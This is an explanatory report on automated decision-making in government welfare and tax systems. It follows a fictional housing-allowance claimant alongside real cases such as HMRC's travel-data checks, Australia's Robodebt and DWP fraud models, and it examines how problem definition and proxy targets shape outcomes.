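# AI in government decisions about people: defining the problem, reviewing the output, and explaining the result

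## How a government decision passes through people and software

Public bodies decide who receives a pension or a disability payment, who gets a visa, whose tax return an inspector checks and which family a social worker visits. Software now does part of this work in most rich countries. It compares a claimant's bank balance with a limit, estimates the chance that a claim contains a mistake, summarises a file for an official, or picks cases for an investigator. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI) in the usual current sense, meaning a model that has learned patterns from past cases or a chatbot that writes text. A good deal of it just applies fixed rules or matches records between two databases.

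Automated decision-making has no agreed definition. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a review of research centred on American local government, recounts how a New York City task force spent its first months failing to agree on what an "automated decision system" was, and whether an Excel spreadsheet could be one. The New Zealand Law Commission, announcing an inquiry in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), took the term to cover digital technology that only assists a decision, which would include almost any office computer. For someone whose rent depends on the result, the label matters less than who made each choice and who could still have changed it. That is why it helps to think of a decision chain, meaning the series of choices, by people and software, that runs from declaring a problem to the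 outcome for one person and any later correction.

### One claim, link by link

Suppose Rosa Lind, who lives in an invented country, receives a monthly housing allowance. She works part-time in a bakery, has one child and qualifies for the full amount. She is the affected person, meaning the person whose benefit, care, liberty or status a government decision concerns.

The process begins with a policy aim. For example, a minister under pressure over the welfare budget promises to cut overpayments by a fifth. The minister and the legislature are responsible for that choice and could have chosen a different aim, such as finding families who qualify for benefits but have never applied.

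Agency officials then decide which data to use. They have their own claim forms and payment records, and they negotiate with the tax authority for payroll records. They can refuse a poor source or look for a better one, within the limits of data protection law and what the other department agrees to. Rosa's bakery files its payroll late in some months, so the tax record shows her earning nothing in March and double in April.

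A data team, inside the agency or at a supplier, then builds the model. The team chooses a proxy for the model to predict, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the agency cares about. Here the proxy is any past case in which an official recorded an overpayment. The software computes Rosa's score from her record, and no person sets it. The score is 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 because her income seems to jump. The team can retrain or withdraw the model but will never see her file.

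An operations manager sets the threshold, the score above which the software flags a case for different treatment. The manager has staff for 2,000 reviews a month and picks 0.70 because it flags about that many cases. At 0.75, the software would not have flagged Rosa's case. A policy team also has a lot of power because it decides what happens after a flag. It can keep payments running during the review or, as in Rosa's agency, stop them on the day the flag appears.

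Tomas, the reviewing official, opens the case. On paper he can clear it, ask for evidence or end the allowance. In practice his choice depends on whether his screen shows the payroll dates, whether he has ten minutes or an hour, and how his supervisor reacts when he clears flagged cases. He asks for evidence, using a template letter that lawyers and communications staff wrote a year earlier, when they decided its length, its deadline and whether it mentions the software. If Rosa's payslips do not satisfy Tomas, she can appeal to another official and then to a tribunal, which can restore her allowance. But the tribunal decides only her case. The threshold and the late payroll data stay the same for everyone else until an audit, by the agency's own auditors or an outside body, examines thousands of cases together. Auditors can recommend a change to any earlier step, but the agency and its minister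 decide whether to make it.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) shows where one such process failed in 2025 at Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0% of spending. Some of that money goes to people who have moved abroad without reporting it. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office match claimants against airline passenger records and identify anyone who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. Both departments knew that the records show an intention to travel, and that a cancelled trip can look like a departure.

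In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff dealt with this weakness by checking payroll records before contacting anyone. They removed 12% of the matches because there was evidence of continuing work in the UK. HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claimants ineligible. For the full rollout in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too hard for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. A workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff made that decision, and also replaced a six-page letter with one of 14 pages and over 70 questions for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The data match had also unintentionally expanded from the last 12 months of travel to the last five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

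HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. According to the National Audit Office, 38% of investigated matches proved ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot on the same basis. HMRC attributes the gap to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by telephone. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 13,700 families wrongly lost their payments. One family had missed a flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching software was crude, but it had been just as crude in the pilot. Most of the avoidable harm came from choices about staffing and paperwork, and from having no single senior official responsible for the whole process.

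The process can also fail at a step that involves no software. New Zealand passed a law in 2025 that requires its welfare ministry to check at least once every 52 weeks whether people on certain payments still qualify. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026) reports that automating parts of these reviews was meant to free frontline staff. The government had expected more people to confirm their details online, but many used paper, staff fell behind, and the ministry wrongly suspended some benefits. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* adds that the ministry could not say how many because the information was in individual client files.

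### Automated decisions, decision support and case selection

A decision is automated when software makes it and no official can change it before it takes effect. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month, came close to this. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and regulations from 2022 treated the result as final in many cases. In *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley links the new application process to a fall in recipients from 16 million to 5.6 million. In January 2025 the High Court struck down the regulations that authorised the checks, and the government appealed.

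With decision support, an official decides after seeing a score, flag, summary or recommendation from the software. Michigan's health department uses an AI tool to check food-aid payments before it issues them. Its chief operating officer told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 payments in three months, far more than a team could manage in a year, and had found more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of them. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) gives some reasons for unease. Under a recent federal law, states with error rates above 6% must pay part of the programme's cost, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10%. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for records to find out whether the tool holds back correct payments. Whether this is decision support depends on what staff do when the tool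 flags a payment.

Software has a narrower role in case selection, where it picks the claims that officials will examine and officials do everything after that. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. In a written answer of 22 October 2026, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation, though the two may feel the same to a claimant who has to find months of bank statements.

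Being selected for review can harm people whose claims are correct, although agencies tend to present case selection as harmless because a person still makes the decision. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK, found that only 21% of Targeted Case Reviews identify a payment error, so roughly four in five people reviewed have a correct claim. An earlier housing benefit algorithm wrongly flagged some 200,000 people, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), and the campaign group put the cost of the unnecessary checks at £4.4 million. A better model would send fewer correct claims to review, which is a fair argument for testing one. HMRC's travel match was also case selection, and it cut off families' income because HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. By April 2026,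 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants.

### What the state owes that a company does not

Rosa has only one housing agency, whereas a driver who dislikes an insurer's pricing software can try another insurer. *ADM and the Machinery of Government*, a chapter that draws on a 2021 report by the Ombudsman of New South Wales in Australia, lists among the differences between public and private automation that people who depend on government services usually cannot go elsewhere or opt out. The most important difference, according to the chapter, is the state's monopoly on public power and coercion, as in taxation, licensing, punishment and detention. Levy and colleagues add that the poorest people deal with government most and so encounter its algorithms most, often without notice.

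The state's powers come from law, and administrative law governs how officials use them. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a guide for British civil servants, and the Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) set out the rules at length. Four of these rules matter most here.

An agency must act within the law and use each power for its intended purpose. In 2014 a court quashed Blackpool council's refusal to consider a new office tenancy for a law firm, because the council was punishing the firm for bringing injury claims against it. Software makes it easier for an agency to act outside the law by accident. If a programmer adds a condition that is not in the statute, the software produces an unlawful decision every time that condition applies. According to the New South Wales chapter, such errors in translating law into code will probably remain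 the most common source of unlawful automation.

An official who has discretion, the legal freedom to choose among outcomes based on the individual case, must not give it up. The official may follow a policy but must stay open to exceptions. Lawyers call a breach of this rule "fettering". In 2016 the Court of Appeal in Britain applied a closely related rule to officials working without software. The court found it irrational to refuse a visa application automatically because an earlier one had failed, when the applicant had sent substantial new evidence. An agency that lets a score settle a discretionary decision is open to the same objection, and the New South Wales chapter concludes that under Australian law such decisions probably cannot be fully automated. How much human review is enough is a separate legal question.

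The agency must also give a fair hearing, which means an unbiased decision-maker and a chance for the affected person to present their case. It must often give reasons, particularly when a decision seriously affects someone's rights or interests. A technical account of the software is not an adequate reason. As the chapter points out, nobody would accept a description of an official's brain chemistry as the reason for a refusal.

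Courts give officials considerable discretion within these rules, but a department can still lose in court over a system that follows its regulations. Universal Credit's monthly earnings calculation once made payments swing whenever a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the department had applied its regulations correctly, but that its refusal to fix the problem was irrational. It is unsettled how far such principles apply to newer systems. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in a passage quoted on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, called a coherent framework for automated decisions arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law".

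### Why agencies automate anyway

Human decision-making also has serious faults. The Government Legal Department's guide accepts that two reasonable officials can look at the same facts and lawfully reach different conclusions, so two neighbours with identical circumstances can receive different payments. A fixed rule in software treats them alike. The New South Wales chapter lists consistency, accuracy and less individual bias among the possible gains, but warns that each case still deserves a decision on its merits.

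Delay is another fault, and it hurts people who need money now. Some models help them directly. The Department for Work and Pensions uses one to identify child maintenance arrangements that may be about to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the time of 49 full-time staff, according to *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, an October 2026 press release from the National Audit Office.

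Cost also makes these systems attractive. Levy and colleagues describe American local governments that receive less funding from higher levels of government, face legal limits on the taxes they can raise, and must make highly visible decisions. Any system that promises to do more with less appeals to them. HMRC estimated that its travel-data scheme would return £14 for every £1 spent, when the Treasury usually expects at least £3. Even the botched first rollout produced an estimated £60 million in gross savings, though HMRC had assumed £128 million for the year.

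These are estimates for particular schemes, mostly by the agencies that run them. Claims about government as a whole are much less well supported. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists the "supposed" £45 billion a year from digitisation under the heading of hype.

### How widely governments use AI

*Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, gives the broadest count of governments using AI. In it, 35 of 36 member countries reported using AI in at least one area of government. Countries most often used it for internal processes such as sorting documents (86%, up from 70% in the 2023 edition of the survey) and for public services (75%, up from 67%). Only 36% used it in policymaking and 33% in oversight. In 15 of the 36 countries, officials used generative AI, the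 kind that writes text, to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions.

The survey answers cover 2023 and 2024, so they miss nearly two years of rapid change, and Germany and the United States did not take part. The survey also counts countries, so a government with one chatbot and a government that scores every benefit claim both count as users. Only 10 of the 36 countries reported measuring the effects of any of their AI systems, which is little support for claims of savings.

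Many public sector workers have started using AI before their employers have adopted it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. About 74% had used AI at work, mostly for emails and documents. In the EU countries, 65% had used generative AI, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. When a welfare officer pastes a file into a chatbot for a summary, the chatbot becomes part of the decision process, even though no minister, manager or data team chose to include it.

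The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. It probably overrepresents technically confident people, and the researchers did not weight it to match the public workforce. Use has very likely risen since, as the share using generative AI in the UK went from 22% in the team's 2023 survey to 55% in this one. Social welfare and housing, the field closest to Rosa's case, had the lowest use of any profession, with 53% using AI of any kind and 19% using it for decision support. The 19% figure comes from a group of 188 people and may be too low, because the survey's definition of decision support described systems that help with medical decisions.

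## Deciding that there is a problem, and whose problem it is

Rosa Lind's trouble began when a minister promised to cut the housing agency's overpayments by a fifth. The agency had been overpaying some families for years, as such agencies do, but no minister had promised to do anything about it. The American political scientist John Kingdon stressed this difference in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how health and transport questions got the attention of the US federal government. He separates conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which people think someone should do something about.

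In Kingdon's account, three streams run through a government more or less independently. Officials and politicians notice problems, because a statistic changes, a disaster happens or people complain about an existing programme. Specialists work up proposals, often long before anyone wants them. Politics changes with elections, new ministers and shifts in the public mood. A subject reaches the agenda when the three streams meet. That tends to happen briefly, and it tends to need a "policy entrepreneur", someone who has a proposal ready, often one older than the problem, and attaches it to whatever problem is getting attention.

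### Where the problem comes from

A savings target like the one Rosa's minister announced sets how much money the agency must find before anyone has checked how much there is to find. An audit estimate, like HMRC's for Child Benefit, at least starts with a measurement. When an error rate carries a penalty, as Michigan's does, officials will naturally come to see the rate itself as the problem. Backlogs have a similar effect. If staff can check 2,000 cases a month and the computer lists 30,000, the other 28,000 start to look like lost money.

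Complaints come from the people affected by decisions. Universal Credit claimants whose payments varied widely with calendar dates knew exactly what was wrong, but the department did not have to treat it as its own problem until a Court of Appeal judgment.

Agencies sometimes start with a solution and then look for a problem that fits it. A supplier may demonstrate a fraud-scoring product and then ask the agency how much fraud it has, or a government may announce a total for digital savings, as Britain's did, and departments then look for tasks that fit. Levy and colleagues quote the philosopher Abraham Kaplan's remark that people tend to frame problems so that the solutions call for whatever they already have. They also give an example of central funding having this effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US federal government greatly expanded its funding of local law enforcement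 to combat terrorism, and local police departments responded by developing surveillance programmes.

An agency's own data can have the same effect. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team working on car loans. They argue that the questions such teams ask depend as much on the available data and methods as on anyone's goals, and that people rarely work out the ethics explicitly while settling the question. The study covers only one company, but the Australian case below suggests that civil servants do much the same.

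An agency can still reasonably take on a manageable piece of a large problem, such as fixing a form when it cannot end poverty. But Levy and colleagues warn that the smaller problem could use up the political attention available for the larger one. They cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that algorithms turned an American debate about what people owe one another into questions of efficiency, such as how to screen out ineligible people.

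### One set of records, several problems

In *Analysing Policy* (2009), the political theorist Carol Bacchi proposes working backwards from a policy's remedy to ask what the policy represents the problem to be. If a government offers women training courses so that more of them reach senior jobs, its policy treats women's lack of training as the problem, whatever ministers say about discrimination. Bacchi then asks what that view takes for granted, what it leaves out, whom it harms and how else the problem could be understood.

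Suppose that in Rosa's country 100,000 households qualify for the housing allowance and 80,000 claim it. Among those who claim, 4,000 get too much and 3,000 get too little, in both cases by an average of 50 crowns a month. The 20,000 households that never claim would be due about 150 crowns each. Half of the overpayments and half of the underpayments start with one question on the claim form, which asks people who are paid every two weeks for their "monthly income".

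If a minister defines the problem as overpayment, it amounts to 200,000 crowns a month, and the remedy is to flag claims, review them and recover the money. Underpayment amounts to 150,000 crowns a month, and the agency could find it by using the same data match to look for families it owes. Unclaimed allowances amount to 3 million crowns a month, fifteen times the overpayments, and the remedy might be letters to likely claimants or automatic enrolment from tax records. If the minister decides the problem is the form, the remedy is to rewrite a question, which would cost little and reduce both overpayments and underpayments, but would bring the minister little publicity.

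All four descriptions are true. Only the remedies for overpayment save the treasury money, which is a respectable reason for a minister to prefer them, but the choice has consequences beyond the budget. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who held that the way people conceive a problem decides which suggestions they entertain and which they dismiss. Once Rosa's agency defines the problem as overpayment, nobody on the data team will propose a letter to the 20,000.

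Bacchi's question brings out the assumptions in a definition, but it cannot show which definition fits the facts. To determine that, the agency needs reliable counts, which its own records may not supply.

### Trouble spots that inspectors create

Suppose the agency makes 1,000 checks a year and sends 800 of them to the northern district and 200 to the southern one, perhaps because the north once had a scandal. The true error rate is 5% in both. Inspectors find 40 errors in the north and 10 in the south, so a chart of errors found makes the north look four times as bad. If the manager divides next year's checks in proportion to errors found, the north gets 800 again and inspectors find 40 errors there again. The same split can repeat every year, with each year's figures seeming to confirm the last.

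Real counts would vary, since 200 checks at a 5% error rate will commonly turn up anywhere from 7 to 13 errors. The split would then drift from year to year, and the rule would not move it back towards equality.

Where the districts do differ, the rule exaggerates the difference. If each district starts with 500 checks and the true rates are 6% in the north and 5% in the south, the ratio of northern to southern checks grows by a fifth every year. After ten years the north gets 86% of the checks because of a difference of one claim in a hundred. If the south has the higher rate instead, and the checks start from the old 800 to 200 split, the south gets more than half of them only after eight annual reallocations.

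In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a related result about software that directs police patrols. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and those records go back into the software. In the mathematical model, the software can then keep sending patrols to the same neighbourhood whatever the true crime rate. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published patrol algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have concentrated police in poorer and mostly non-white areas, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The first study is a proof about a model and the second is a simulation, so they show how the loop works but not how often it occurs in real police forces.

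This kind of loop is hard to detect from inside. Developers often use arrests as a stand-in for crime, and Passi and Barocas note that the test data in such cases usually come from the same process as the training data. If both carry the same distortion, the model will score well and nobody can tell when it is wrong.

The manager in Rosa's agency can start by dividing errors by checks. Forty errors in 800 checks and 10 in 200 are both 5%, so the apparent northern problem disappears. This comparison works only if inspectors choose cases the same way in both districts. If southern inspectors follow up tip-offs while northern ones take files in order, the two rates measure different things. The agency can solve this by checking some randomly drawn claims each year, which also helps it find errors that nobody thought to look for.

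### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a backlog of unreviewed cases. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation of six people involved, reconstructs the scheme's origin from officials' emails. Early in 2014, managers in the compliance branch of the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, were collecting ideas for doing more reviews with less work. One wrote that his immediate interest was the tax office's payroll data, and asked colleagues to suggest any other data source with a "big bang application".

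The department had long compared the yearly pay that employers reported to the tax office with the income claimants declared each fortnight. For 2013-14 the comparison found mismatches for 260,000 people, and staff could review about 30,000. In October 2014 an official counted 866,857 matches from the three previous years that nobody had followed up. By December a draft proposal was using that figure as its number of "interventions", with x's as placeholders for the savings, which were put at A$1.2 billion in January.

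Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014, and a week later he asked for options to strengthen the integrity of welfare payments, especially against fraud. This closely fits Kingdon's theory, because the proposal had existed since March, before there was a problem to attach it to.

A mismatch between two records does not prove a debt, as Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, points out in the overview of her findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She adds that staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year, and those had probably yielded most of the money. The 866,857 matches were largely what was left over. Many claimants also had irregular earnings and pay periods that did not line up with the benefit fortnight, so, as Holmes observes, mistakes in declaring income were hard to avoid.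 The matches could therefore be seen as evidence that the department had a reporting problem, which it could have addressed by making income easier to report.

To save money from the backlog, the department had to drop the slow part of a review, in which an officer asked employers what they had paid and when. For over thirty years, officers had sometimes averaged a yearly income figure, but as a last resort and with care. The new scheme did so automatically whenever a claimant failed to supply an acceptable explanation.

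Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while off benefit, then lost the job and spent 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The software spreads the yearly income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person truthfully declared no earnings. If, to keep the rules simple, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that the person should have received only A$50 a fortnight. It finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, and the scheme's 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging over those dates would have produced no debt, but employers only had to name the financial year.

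According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, departmental data show that only around 5% of people on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had stable income over a financial year. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

The department had its own warning in November 2014, when a project officer tried averaging on a set of matches from 2010-11 and 94% came out as overpayments. That could mean that nearly everyone with a mismatch owed money, or that the method almost always produced a debt, whether or not one was owed. Comparing the results with completed manual reviews would have helped show which was true.

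Objections came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy. Its advisers wrote in November 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which assesses income by the fortnight, and one of its lawyers gave similar but more hesitant advice in December. Two officials later told the anti-corruption investigators that they had found the idea laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they did not tell Human Services this. A February 2015 brief told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March said that it would not, and did not mention averaging. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

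In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. A manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and a deputy secretary at Social Services had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that this clears him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet.

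In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. Full rollout came in September 2016, with 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of the people whose cases the online system had handled, had debts based on averaging. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that such debts were legally invalid. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Holmes, reporting in July 2023, called the evidence of welfare fraud minuscule.

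One of her 57 recommendations was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. A private bill on the subject, introduced in September 2026, was still before the House of Representatives in November, according to the Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức, 2026).

### Writing the problem down

A problem definition states what is wrong, for whom, and what would count as fixing it. Officials should write it before anyone names a product, and it should make sense to a reader who has never heard of AI. "The agency lacks a modern fraud detection tool" fails this test because only a tool could solve it. A usable definition for Rosa's agency might be that 4,000 households a month are paid too much and 3,000 too little, that half of these mistakes start with the income question, and that the agency will have succeeded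 when both numbers have halved without any family losing a correct payment.

The evidence comes next, with its source, date and gaps. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the data and assumptions behind any savings they expect from compliance work, and give them to the finance department for testing. A note that 866,857 was a count of mismatches, and that nobody knew how many were debts, would have made the A$1.2 billion savings estimate much harder to justify.

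The problem statement should also name who gains and who loses, counting lost time as a loss. Robodebt saved staff time by shifting the work to claimants, who had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier. The department's website had been telling people to keep payslips for six months.

The next step is to list possible remedies, including several that need no new technology and the option of leaving things alone. Rosa's agency could reword the question, hire reviewers, or ignore errors below a certain sum. The last option deserves more attention than it usually gets. Holmes could not establish how many of the Robodebt recoveries were too small to cover the cost of collecting them. Green, writing about fairness in algorithms generally, recommends also looking at the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm that follows for people who come off badly. For a housing allowance,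 reducing that harm might simply mean continuing payments during a review.

Consultation has to happen while the definition of the problem can still change. Human Services consulted no outside body with an interest in welfare before Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consult the main advocacy bodies before implementing projects that modify the social security system, but a meeting in the week before launch would satisfy that wording. Its recommendation on front-line staff is better, because it calls for consultation while a programme is still in design. Officers who had spent years telephoning employers about fortnightly pay could have quickly explained that a yearly total does not show how much a person earned in each fortnight.

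The *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, can help agencies run such discussions. It is designed to support early deliberation about public sector AI proposals among people with different stakes in them. Because the guidebook starts from an AI proposal, an agency would do well to finish its problem statement before using it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of AI ethics toolkits, recommends that they do more to support the non-technical side of the work, including conversations with people who have no technical background. One exception it mentions is the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which is for community groups that want to argue their own case.

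Finally, someone signs off on the decision. The last page of Robodebt's draft proposal of December 2014 had a checklist, marked "yes" for whether anyone had assessed the legal risk and "no" for whether the plan needed legislation. The anti-corruption investigators found no evidence that anyone had consulted a departmental lawyer about either answer. If each answer had a name and date beside it, the next reader would have known whom to ask. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers responding to an AI system, adds two useful records: a list of who took part and why they were included, and a log of arguments and counter-arguments. The log keeps objections on record through staff changes and through breaks like the Christmas shutdown that began just as the Social Services lawyers finished their advice.

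### Ministers and the people they consult

It is fair to question why all these consultees should have a say, since voters elect governments to decide what needs fixing. Australia's Coalition won the 2013 election with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. Its leader, Tony Abbott, had said beforehand that he wanted to tell the public service what to do on day one, rather than rely on it to tell him. Advocacy groups are not elected, and they represent some claimants but not others, and rarely taxpayers. Consultation also takes months that a minister may not have.

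The procedure above leaves the decision with the minister, though, who only has to hear certain things first. Amsterdam consulted a council that included benefit recipients about its welfare-fraud model, heard their objections and went ahead with a pilot anyway. Robodebt took more control from elected politicians than any advocacy group could have, because Cabinet approved the scheme without learning how it worked or that government lawyers doubted it. Averaging would have required Parliament to change the rules retrospectively for benefits people had already received. Holmes thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public. The government never introduced one, and that is a greater concern for democratic control than a meeting with welfare groups.

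The objection is stronger as a warning that consultation can do little when a government has made up its mind. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the Minister for Human Services and set out most of what was wrong with Robodebt, including the averaging. The scheme ran for almost three more years. The people most affected are also scattered, and many do not know that anyone else has the same problem. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022), a proposal for involving people in the design of AI for contested policies, therefore emphasizes "public formation", roughly the process by which people with a common stake find each other and start to argue as a group. The idea is sensible but has had little testing. The case for consulting early still rests mainly on schemes like Robodebt, where nobody consulted early and the missing information was easy to get. There are far fewer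 examples of agencies that asked first and changed their minds.

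## Turning the problem into something a model can predict

Suppose Rosa's agency has written down its problem properly, reworded the confusing income question, and wants to try a model on the remaining mistakes. A model learns from past cases with known answers, then estimates the answer for a new case. The agency wants to know whether each household is getting the right amount, but nobody has recorded that for all 80,000 households, so the data team has to find something in the records that comes close.

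### From aim to action

The problem definition sets the aim of correct payments. The team then needs a target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict. Ideally this would be whether a claim is wrong today, but the agency has only the proxy used for Rosa's score, an official's record of a past overpayment. Using that proxy leaves the 3,000 underpaid households out of the project, probably without anyone mentioning them.

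The model learns from past cases, called the training data. Only claims that officials reviewed have a known answer, and officials did not choose those claims evenly. If they rarely checked self-employed people, the training data will contain few examples of them for the model to learn from.

The model then gives each claim a score. Rosa's 0.74 means a 74% chance of error only if the model is calibrated, so that about 74 of every 100 claims with that score turn out to contain errors. If inspectors find errors in only 21 of every 100, the scores may still rank claims sensibly, but Tomas will greatly overestimate the chance of error in Rosa's claim if he reads her score as a probability. The last two steps are setting the threshold and deciding what action follows a flag.

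The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model of this kind since May 2022 for advances on Universal Credit, which are early payments to people who cannot wait for their first regular one. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the model learns from past claims and scores each new request for the likelihood of fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. Caseworkers do not see the score, and because the department mixes in a randomly chosen control group, they do not know whether the model chose the case.

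That control group is the best part of the design. It let the department estimate that the model is around three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk, and it produces known outcomes for requests the model would have passed over. The department also found that the model refers too many claimants aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud caseworkers confirm in those groups. The model saved an estimated £4.4 million in three years, but DWP has no separate figure for the model's cost.

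Official definitions also shape the target variable. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) no longer counts underpayments that result from claimants' own mistakes, which the department reports in another publication. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts them at £3.7 billion in 2025-26, about three times the underpayments caused by officials. A team that took its definition of error from the main statistics would leave these underpayments out of what its model predicts.

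The auditors also disagree with DWP about who is to blame for some errors. When claimants misreport income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records this as claimant error even when its own files hold the correct amount. It overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to take account of income from other benefits. A model trained on those labels would learn to flag unreliable claimants for errors that the department could have caught by checking its own files.

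### How the question changes along the way

Fieldwork by Passi and Barocas shows how a series of reasonable steps can take a team far from its original question. One of them worked on the data science team of a large American company. Its subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

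Some colleagues thought lead quality depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and decided to judge leads by whether a particular dealer would finance a particular person. Then the data scientists found that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. Credit scores seemed a reasonable substitute, but the company had them for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval. Business analysts therefore suggested sorting people into those above 500 and those below, and this became the task.

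Many people fell between 476 and 525, where the models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data did not help, the team decided against buying commercial data, and the company halted the project two months later. By then a business analyst was blaming the failure on the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, and the explanation no longer included the original question of what dealers wanted.

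Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Had the model worked, CarCorp would have treated people with scores below 500 as poor leads, though nobody had discussed in a meeting whether that was fair to them. An agency can guard against this by recording each substitution as it happens, the reason for it, and the people it leaves out. In Rosa's agency, the first entry would be: "We used recorded overpayments instead of wrong payments because we have the records. This leaves out underpaid households."

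### Cost for sickness, removal for harm

A substitution can also produce a model that predicts its target accurately and still treats people badly. In the best-known case, from the United States in the 2010s, hospitals used commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined the software using the records of one large hospital.

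The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that choosing patients by sickness would have raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, the disparity fell by 84%. The fault lay almost entirely in the target variable, since the data and most of the method stayed the same.

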